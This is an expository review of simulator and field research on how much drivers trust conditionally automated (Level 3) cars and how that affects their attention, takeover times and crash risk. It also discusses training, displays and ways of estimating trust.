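| Automated driving, last 30 seconds before the request | 41% |
| At the request | 37% |
| One second later | 8% |
| First six seconds after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 seconds after the request | 71% |

Drivers took about 15 seconds to start looking at the road as much as they did in ordinary driving. The automation was off after six seconds, so they drove by hand for at least nine seconds while paying less attention to the road than usual. At 80 km/h, the car covers 200 metres in that time.

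At the moment of the request, 37% of drivers were looking at the road, but a second later at least three-quarters of them had looked away to read the display. Absorption in a phone therefore can't explain the drop to 8%. Some of the 15 seconds resulted from the way this car presented its request, and an attentive driver would have needed that time too. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest projecting the message onto the windscreen, although drivers might then focus on the message instead of the road behind it. Their study can't separate the effect of the display from that of the non-driving task, because no group received the same requests after watching the road throughout.

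Drivers' gaze in the six seconds after a takeover request barely changed between the first and fourth requests. In the meta-analysis, however, drivers responded one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Practice may speed up drivers' responses before it changes where they look. If so, takeover time would be an especially misleading measure of readiness in experienced users.

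Drivers who seldom glance at the road do not necessarily drive badly. In a doctoral thesis on the effects of automation, Pipkorn reports that drivers who received a request to take over before a hazard appeared generally drove and responded much as they did in a baseline condition. A new hazard during the 15 seconds would be more likely to catch the driver unprepared, but failure during that period has not been proven.

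Hua and colleagues found no universally accepted threshold for how long a driver needs to take over. They consider ten seconds often enough after an undemanding task, but not necessarily after a deeply distracting one or when an obstacle appears suddenly. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers took about seven seconds to regain situational awareness. Lacuna Agency's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, a simulator project with two British universities, aimed to establish a threshold for the UK's equivalent of the fallback-ready user.

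Drivers also have to understand what their car is doing. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, had 16 people use a hidden-driver car on a public highway, with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes. Some were confused about which mode they were in after switching off Level 3. A driver who takes over promptly but thinks the car is still steering will record a short takeover time even though nobody is steering.

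### City streets and summarising the news

*Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (2026) tested whether road type and task type affect Level 3 takeovers. Eighteen people each drove in a simulator under all six combinations of road (highway or city) and task (listening to music, watching an entertainment video or summarising news).

In the city, drivers reacted more slowly, reported a higher workload and spread their gaze more widely. Some of that wider gaze is probably good driving, since a junction has more places to check. Summarising the news delayed drivers the most, made them slowest to return their gaze after a request and left them least aware of the situation.

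The news result comes closer to showing absorption than most findings in this field, because drivers were late to look back at the road as well as to put their hands back on the wheel. It also differs from the meta-analysis, in which mentally demanding tasks did not significantly lengthen takeovers. This may be because many laboratory tasks, such as remembering a string of digits, are easy to drop, while someone composing a summary wants to finish the sentence. But the study can't isolate the effect of mental effort, because the three tasks also differ in other ways. Music, for example, leaves the eyes free. The city results matter mainly for future cars, since UN Regulation 157 restricts Level 3 systems to motorway-type roads.

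### Distances and the car's emergency stop

A few seconds of delay cover a lot of ground, especially at the higher speeds that the regulation now allows:

| Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds (average takeover time) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 7 seconds | 117 m | 253 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| 15 seconds | 250 m | 542 m |

An announced takeover is less dangerous than these distances can make it seem. After a request, the car continues to steer, keep its distance and brake for obstacles until the driver takes control. If nobody does, it normally waits at least ten seconds and then stops. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² stops after about 19 seconds and 520 metres. At 60 km/h, it needs about 14 seconds and 200 metres.

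The emergency stop greatly weakens the argument that a distracted driver will crash by responding too late to a takeover request. If the driver ignores the request, the car will probably stop in a motorway lane, which is dangerous but far better than an uncontrolled car at full speed.

The stop does not protect a driver who responds too soon, because the system that was watching the road is off once the driver takes control. Someone who takes the wheel after two seconds without understanding the traffic may be in more danger than someone who misses the request altogether. The car's check that the driver is attentive reduces this risk, but a driver can pass it by glancing at the road without taking much in. For announced takeovers, then, how well the driver takes over matters more than how quickly.

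The emergency stop doesn't help in a silent failure either, because nothing triggers it. Suppose a stopped lorry comes into view 250 metres ahead, the car fails to detect it, and the driver needs 2.7 seconds from looking up to braking hard at 8 m/s². At 60 km/h, the driver can look up as late as 11 seconds after the lorry appears and still stop in time. At 130 km/h, they must look up within two seconds. Someone who glances at the road every ten seconds would always see the lorry in time at 60 km/h, but only one time in five at 130 km/h. If putting down a phone adds 1.3 seconds, the driver at 130 km/h has less than one second to look up.

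Drivers in Gothenburg often looked away for longer than that. During automated driving, 38% of their glances away from the road lasted more than two seconds, compared with 2% in manual driving. The longest lasted about five minutes. Of every 100 glances, the seven that lasted more than 20 seconds total at least 140 seconds, while the 62 that lasted two seconds or less total at most 124. A hazard that appears while the driver is looking away is therefore more likely to occur during a very long glance than a short one. Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that an event without a notification could lead to a severe crash, and that the car must always issue a request when it needs the driver.

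### Feeling aware and reacting late

A study at Macquarie University in Sydney tested whether people notice that their awareness has slipped. Nasser, Morrison and their co-workers published it in *Applied Ergonomics*, and Downes (2025) describes it for the university in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*. Participants covered about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. They rated their own awareness of the situation, and the researchers measured how far they travelled before reacting to hazards. Some hazards came with warning, such as a vehicle with its indicator on, and others were sudden, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

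Drivers using the automation rated their awareness higher than those driving manually, yet travelled further before reacting to both kinds of hazard. Nasser attributes this to drivers being "out of the loop", meaning that those who have handed over control and come to trust the car pay less attention to what it is doing, and then can't get back into the task quickly.

Higher ratings paired with later reactions are worrying for Level 3, because drivers who feel well informed have no reason to look up. This pattern also fits the experiment in which drivers' predicted awareness rose the more they looked at a Tetris game.

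How far the study applies to Level 3 is unclear. Neither Downes' article nor Macquarie University's media release, *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*, gives the level of automation, the number of participants or the size of the differences. The drivers had to react to hazards in traffic, and Nasser's example of the danger is a fatal 2016 crash in a Tesla using Autopilot, which requires constant supervision. Both suggest that the driver was supervising the car, as at Level 2. A Level 3 car would normally deal with the pedestrian itself, so the closest equivalent is a silent failure.

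Drivers may also react late even when they notice a hazard in time. A driver may see the indicator flashing but wait for the car to slow down, as it has done before. That driver is right to rate their awareness highly, but relies on the car for a second too long. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, found a similar pattern. Most drivers responded early to hazards when driving by hand, but tended to wait and react when supervising a Level 2 car. The study links this to their change in role from operator to supervisor.

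Eye tracking could help separate the two explanations. If drivers using automation look at the pedestrian just as early but brake later, they are probably waiting for the car. If they look later, they have missed the hazard. This matters because a waiting driver might need only a clear sign that the car has not detected the pedestrian, whereas a driver looking elsewhere first needs something to make them look up. Nasser's explanation also depends on growing trust, but the university's accounts don't describe any measurement of it.

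### Silent tailgating in Los Angeles

In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared announced and silent failures in a simulated Level 3 car. The car followed another vehicle at about 60 km/h and began to follow too closely two to four minutes into each drive. When the vehicle ahead slowed and a collision was less than five seconds away, the screen displayed either an instruction to brake or nothing. Each participant drove in light and heavy traffic, with and without the warning.

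UC Davis' project summary, *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, reports that the probability of a collision was 6% with a warning and as high as 52% without one. Some of that gap may come from the warning telling drivers what to do as well as that they were needed, but a difference this large is still strong evidence that silent failures are much harder to handle than announced ones.

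The experiment included no film, phone or other non-driving task, so it is not evidence about distraction. Drivers who had nothing to do but face the road still crashed in up to half of the drives without a warning. In training, they had watched the car keep a safe distance, so they may have seen the gap closing and expected the car to correct it, much as the Macquarie drivers may have done. A driver looking at a phone would presumably do worse, but the study doesn't show how much worse.

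In 2026, Correa-Jullian and colleagues analysed how the failures affected trust in 50 of the 72 participants. They did not test whether trust affects safety, despite the paper's title. Before the drives, 74% agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards only 28% did. Trust ratings after individual drives averaged 4.66 out of 7 with a warning and 3.90 without. Drives without a warning ended in more collisions, so the crash may have lowered trust more than the missing warning did.

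The paper leaves the comparison of trust with crashes and reaction times to future work. The team could check whether people who trusted automation more at the start crashed more often when the car gave no warning. But comparing the 25 most trusting drivers with the other 25 in a single drive without a warning could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as crashes in 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A correlation also would not show whether trust caused the crashes, so experiments that deliberately raise or lower trust are more informative.

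Research on helping drivers handle silent failures also tends to concern lower levels of automation. For example, *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied ways to mitigate such failures in a simulated Level 2 car.

### What crash records can settle

Data from real crashes would be the most direct evidence, but very little exists. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies in the United States to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system had been on in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order covers both Level 3 cars and robotaxis, but only Mercedes-Benz was selling Level 3 cars in the country in 2025.

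So few cars would probably have few crashes even if their drivers were dangerously inattentive. Suppose 1,000 owners each use a Level 3 system for 100 hours a year at an average of 30 km/h, covering a total of three million kilometres a year. If people driving by hand on the same roads had one injury crash every ten million kilometres, the Level 3 cars would need to go ten years, or 30 million kilometres, without an injury crash before researchers could be 95% confident that their rate was no higher.

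A larger fleet would solve that problem but would not show what caused the crashes. Level 3 systems run only in conditions that suit them, so a fair comparison needs manual driving on the same roads in similar traffic. A car's data recorder can help show whether the system was on and whether it had issued a takeover request, but not whether the driver trusted it too much. Even if every driver in a set of crashes had been watching a film, researchers would still need to know how many other drivers watched films and arrived safely.

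If a driver takes over after four seconds and hits another car after ten, the automation is already off, so in a simple count the crash would be counted as manual driving, even though the Gothenburg drivers were still looking at the road less than usual at that point. The 30-second window in the American order is long enough to include such a crash.

A single well-documented crash would still prove that a Level 3 car can miss an obstacle and issue no takeover request while its driver is looking at a screen. It would not show how often this happens, or whether a more sceptical driver would have been watching the road.

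## What happens when trust is changed on purpose

Drivers who trust a car more tend to watch the road less, but that could be because people who like technology do both. An experiment can rule this out by randomly assigning people to an introduction that raises or lowers trust. Each group then has roughly the same share of technology enthusiasts, so any later difference between the groups must come from the introduction or from chance.

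The difference need not come from trust, however, because researchers can assign an introduction but not an attitude. Suppose an introduction raises trust by a points, each extra point of trust delays a takeover by b seconds, and the introduction adds d seconds in other ways, for example by leaving out useful practice. The total delay is:

ab + d

If a is 0.5, b is 0.4 and d is 0.9, the delay is 1.1 seconds, of which trust accounts for only 0.2 seconds. A researcher who attributed the whole delay to trust would conclude that each point of trust adds 2.2 seconds, more than five times the true figure of 0.4. If the introduction doesn't change trust at all, ab is zero whatever b is, and the researcher can't learn the effect of trust from the experiment.

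### Two introductions and six crashes

The strongest experimental case for trust as a cause comes from *Introduction Matters*, by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018). Forty people drove a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway for 17 minutes. Beforehand, one group received an introduction meant to raise trust and the other an introduction meant to lower it. FAAC's *Driver Research*, an article by a simulator manufacturer, describes how the two versions differed:

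- **Video.** Both groups watched the same explanation of automated driving. The trust-lowering version added a scene in which someone took over in a situation that was not critical.
- **Text.** One group read that a takeover was possible at any time, the other that it was possible but unlikely.
- **Practice drive.** Everyone received one takeover request during a drive of about two minutes. The trust-raising group took over on an empty road, while the trust-lowering group had to avoid a broken-down vehicle at short notice.

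In the main drive, participants had a non-driving task and faced three situations. Taking over was optional in the first and third, but in the second they had to take over to avoid a collision.

The group with the trust-raising introduction reported moderately higher trust, looked less at the road and instruments, and looked more at the task. In the required takeover, these drivers responded 1.15 seconds later on average, and their shortest time to collision was 0.93 seconds lower. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. If each group had 20 people, chance alone would split six crashes this unevenly about 2% of the time.

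Accounts of the optional takeovers conflict. According to the study's summary, the trust-raising group had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the automation, but FAAC reports that the trust-lowering group took control more often. FAAC's version fits the other results better, but it is second-hand.

### The same practice for everyone

Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022) point out in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance* that the trust-lowering group had practised an emergency that resembled the later test. Its drivers may have avoided the obstacle because they had recently avoided another one, regardless of how much they trusted the car. Both groups had practised one takeover, so they differed in the kind of practice, not the amount.

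The trust-lowering group watched the road more, and practice at swerving can't explain this as easily as it can explain the crash result. The gaze result is therefore better evidence for an effect of trust, but it has other possible explanations. Those drivers had just learned that vehicles break down on this road, and according to FAAC they received an explicit reminder that they were responsible for safety. Either could make a person look up without changing their opinion of the automation.

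At Purdue University, Souders and colleagues showed 134 drivers a video about the levels of automation and the limits of the simulated Level 3 car, then gave them all the same practice. The video ended with a reminder to watch for hazards and be ready to take over for one group, and with the possible benefits of Level 4 or 5 cars for the other. Neither the drivers nor the experimenter who dealt with them knew which group each driver was in.

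Participants typed sums into a tablet during three motorway drives of seven to ten minutes. Each drive ended with a questionable moment, such as the car braking late for slower traffic. Only the second drive required a takeover, for a broken-down vehicle hidden behind a bus. Three collisions occurred, two in the reminder group and one in the benefits group. The benefits group took control 0.13 seconds sooner, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 seconds sooner to 0.11 seconds later. Its members looked at the road about 14% less, but the interval runs from 36% less to 15% more, so a moderate effect on gaze remains possible.

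The two endings also produced no significant difference in rated trust, either straight after the video or after the drives. In the formula above, a was close to zero. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Körber and colleagues' conclusion about trust, because it didn't produce the difference in trust needed to test it. It suggests that a few optimistic sentences at the end of an otherwise accurate video do little harm. Participants had also heard that their pay depended partly on safety, which may have made both groups cautious. The two groups took control 163 and 158 times, although only one drive in three required it.

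Changes over the three drives are more informative. The share of time participants looked at the road fell by roughly a fifth from each drive to the next, while their trust ratings did not change significantly. Yet their takeovers became safer, with the shortest time to collision rising by about 0.76 seconds per drive. Everyone met the events in the same order, so differences between the events may explain part of this.

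In the same data, drivers who rated their trust one point higher on a five-point scale looked at the road about 11% less, a result just short of statistical significance. This is the familiar correlation between trusting the car more and looking at the road less, but the experiment failed to change trust, so it cannot show whether trust causes the difference.

An introduction may also keep affecting what people do after it stops affecting their trust ratings, so ratings alone may not show whether it worked. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) encouraged 42 people to over-trust or under-trust a system, then showed them 30 videos of takeover situations. The system was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Participants' stated trust quickly adjusted to its accuracy, whichever expectation they had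 started with, but their behaviour still reflected that expectation.

### Faster takeovers without a measured change in trust

In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to improve takeovers directly. They assigned 48 new drivers in China to three groups of 16. The first learned only how to operate the system. The second also studied crashes, the car's limits, and the driver's responsibilities and legal liability. The third received all of this and practised a takeover four times, with feedback on speed and accuracy. Their instructions broke the takeover into steps, starting with leaving the non-driving task and scanning the road and mirrors.

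In the simulator, each driver met roadworks or dense fog four times, with six or ten seconds' notice, while doing a task on a screen. Both trained groups looked back at the road sooner than the basic group and took over about 0.8 seconds faster. The practice made no detectable difference to either time, but the drivers who had practised reported less workload and stayed about 11 cm closer to the centre of the lane than the basic group.

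Rated trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.2). Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefits of the full training came from skill and control of attention, not from lower trust. But with 16 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, and studying crashes may well have reduced trust by less than that. Elsewhere in their discussion, the researchers themselves suggest that the lessons on responsibility may have "recalibrated" trust.

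The training also made drivers use less of the freedom that a Level 3 car offers. Before the takeover request, the trained groups spent 11 to 13 percentage points more of their time looking at the road ahead than the basic group, and those who had practised completed fewer tasks. They may have responded faster partly because they were less busy. Wang and colleagues told participants to supervise the car, and the lessons referred to "supervisory duties", which a Level 3 driver doesn't have.

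These results weaken the case that trust explains the difference in takeover time between the groups in Körber and colleagues' experiment. In China, lessons without takeover practice cut takeover time by 0.85 seconds, about three-quarters of that difference. The comparison is rough because the drivers, tasks and hazards differed, but reminding people of their responsibilities could plausibly account for much of the difference even if trust stayed the same. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez in which training about the driver's responsibilities led to faster takeovers than training about the system's limits.

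Training can improve takeovers while raising trust. In a Level 2 simulator experiment with 36 drivers, an interactive programme that let people learn from mistakes led to more effective takeovers than reading the manual did, and also raised their trust. This strongly suggests that lower trust is not the only route to better takeovers.

A cleaner test would combine the two trust messages with the two kinds of practice, giving four groups. Researchers could then compare drivers who had different messages but the same practice. If the trust-raising message increased the share of drivers who crashed from 10% to 30%, they would need about 62 people per message, or 124 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Souders and colleagues recruited slightly more than that, so the study is feasible. The messages would have to change trust without mentioning responsibility, for instance by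 giving different but believable figures for how often the car needs help.

### Briefings and experience

Researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute compared the effects of instruction and use in a Level 2 simulator. They gave 55 drivers a five-minute briefing that covered either the bare minimum, how the system works, or what its limits are. The drivers then took a short practice drive and supervised the automation for 15 minutes, until the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle.

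Trust rose in all three groups, and the briefings made no significant difference to the rise:

| Average trust (0–100) | Minimal briefing | How it works | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 58.5 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| After the briefing | 60.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| After the practice drive | 68.5 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| After the main drive | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.8 |

Most of the increase came by the end of the short practice drive, before the main drive. Trust also rose in the group that learned about the limits, which finished with the highest average. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to direct experience, which is plausible, but no group skipped the drives for comparison. With only 15 to 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest effect of the briefings.

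Drivers whose trust rose more reported more mind-wandering (r = 0.30), so differences in trust growth accounted for about 9% of the variation in mind-wandering. Although this was an experiment, the researchers did not assign how much each driver's trust rose, so inattention may have raised trust instead of the reverse. Drivers also rated their mind-wandering from memory, just after an emergency.

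Drivers briefed on how the system works took over significantly faster than those briefed on its limits, with median times of 2.1 and 2.8 seconds. The first group also looked longer at the car's displays. The published reaction times cover 21 people in a group of 20, so the result needs some caution. But the study is another case in which instruction changed takeovers without a measured difference in trust.

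The simulated weather was good, and the researchers suggest that people who had heard about fog and rain may have expected trouble only in those conditions. A list of limits could therefore make drivers less watchful in conditions that aren't on it.

### Displays, pauses and reminders

A car could also help drivers adjust their trust from moment to moment by showing how certain its detections are. Wang and colleagues cite Lee and Pitts (2024), who found that displaying the car's confidence in detecting obstacles led to safer transfers of control. In an earlier simulator experiment, Helldin and others (2013) showed some drivers how uncertain the automation was. Those drivers trusted it less, took over faster when necessary, and spent less time looking at the road. Lower trust usually goes with more monitoring, but the display presumably reduced these drivers' need to check for themselves.

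In Souders and colleagues' experiment, the car played one chime as an early warning when its confidence was low and three when the driver had to take over. The researchers suggest that the early warning may have helped the group told about future benefits respond as well as the other group. The experiment can't test this because every driver heard the chimes.

Uncertainty displays also have a serious limit at Level 3, because they can show only the uncertainty that the car's software registers. If the sensors miss a stopped lorry completely, the display may show full confidence, and a driver who relies on it would have even less reason to look up.

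Petersen and colleagues found that drivers reported more trust in the car, and did better at their touchscreen task, when it announced stopped vehicles aloud. The drivers also looked at the road less, but this doesn't show that they trusted the car too much, since a car that announces obstacles leaves them less to watch for.

Explanations after a failure could raise or lower trust. A driver told that low sun dazzled the camera learns when to expect the problem again, but one told that the fault has been fixed may forget about it. Any test needs a group that gets no explanation, because trust can recover without one, as it did after the simulated car swerved out of its lane. Researchers would also need to check whether trust returned to a level justified by the car's performance, since an explanation that only reassures people could make over-trust worse.

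Pausing a film or game at the takeover request can change drivers' behaviour without needing to change their trust. It removes the temptation to finish a scene, and the sudden stop also serves as a signal. Wang and colleagues' experiment offers indirect evidence on how much this might help. Drivers could stop one task whenever they liked, while the other kept presenting numbers at a fixed pace. Takeover times were almost the same with both (p = 0.95), perhaps because drivers dropped either task as soon as they heard the request.

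The pace of the task mattered more before the request. Training widened the area drivers scanned during the task they could pause, but not during the one that kept going. Tasks that pause regularly during the drive might therefore improve drivers' awareness more than tasks that stop only at the handover. The rules now require tasks to stop at the handover, not to pause during the drive, and people might dislike a film that stopped every few minutes.

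Camera-based monitoring can likewise change where drivers look without changing what they expect the car to do. In test-track experiments with cars that drivers had to supervise, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit a stationary object while looking at it. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it, and a camera tracking their gaze can't detect that expectation.

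Level 3 cars are legally required to check that the driver is available, and a camera could also detect what the driver is doing. Wang and colleagues suggest giving longer notice or stronger warnings to drivers whose tasks are hard to interrupt. Longer notice is possible only for limits that are known in advance, such as planned roadworks.

The evidence for all these measures comes from simulators and test tracks, not public roads. The Drive Pilot study recorded a rise in trust in real traffic, but everyone used the same system, so the study didn't compare ways of changing trust or test whether the rise made takeovers worse.

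### Estimating trust during the drive

If a car could estimate its driver's trust, it could give extra warnings only to drivers who seemed to trust it too much. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) describes an attempt to estimate trust during takeovers. Each participant went through eight events, with hazards such as a deer or a bus stopping suddenly. To produce different levels of trust, the researchers made every takeover request correct for one group, while for the others four of the eight events were either false alarms or misses.

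Ding, Hu and colleagues report in *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust* that a model using skin conductance, heart rate and eye movements predicted drivers' trust decisions with 89.1% accuracy. They cite another model that used the brain's electrical activity to classify trust as low, medium or high with 88.44% accuracy. The first approach is closer to practical use in a car, because few commuters would wear electrodes on their scalp.

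A detector with such accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms if the state it looks for is rare. Suppose a driver over-trusts the car in 50 of 1,000 moments, and a detector correctly classifies 89% of moments of each kind. It catches about 45 of the 50, but also raises about 105 false alarms in the other 950. Only 30% of its alerts are then correct, and drivers might soon ignore them. The example is also generous because it assumes the detector can identify over-trust, while the published models estimate only trust.

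Ding and colleagues take a different approach, modelling the decision to trust as a process that unfolds over time. The driver accumulates evidence for and against relying on the car until it reaches one of two thresholds. They fitted the model to 7,200 observations from a simulator in which they varied the car's reliability and the difficulty of the driving. Drivers decided faster when the car was more reliable. The risk of over-trust by time t is then:

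U(t) = F(t) × (1 − R)

F(t) is the probability that the driver has decided to trust the car by time t, and R is the probability that the car succeeds. If 70% of drivers decide to trust the car within three seconds, and it succeeds 90% of the time, the risk is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%.

This calculation counts over-trust whenever a driver trusts the car and it fails, whereas the term usually means trusting a car more than its ability warrants. It would therefore count every failure as over-trust even for a driver who knows that the car fails one time in ten and reasonably decides to rely on it. The formula also assumes that the driver's decision is independent of whether the car fails on that occasion. On a real road, low sun could both blind the camera and make the driver wary, and the formula would then overstate the risk.

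A model fitted to one driver might suit a car better than a single model for everyone. Jeevanandam and Jain designed their model of trust, perceived risk and workload so that about eight minutes of one person's driving would be enough to fit it, and a car could then keep adjusting it. But they collected the ratings by pausing the simulator at junctions and asking the driver. They also recorded heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity and gaze, but did not analyse them in that paper. A Level 3 car on a motorway would have to rely on signals like these or interrupt its driver to ask for ratings.
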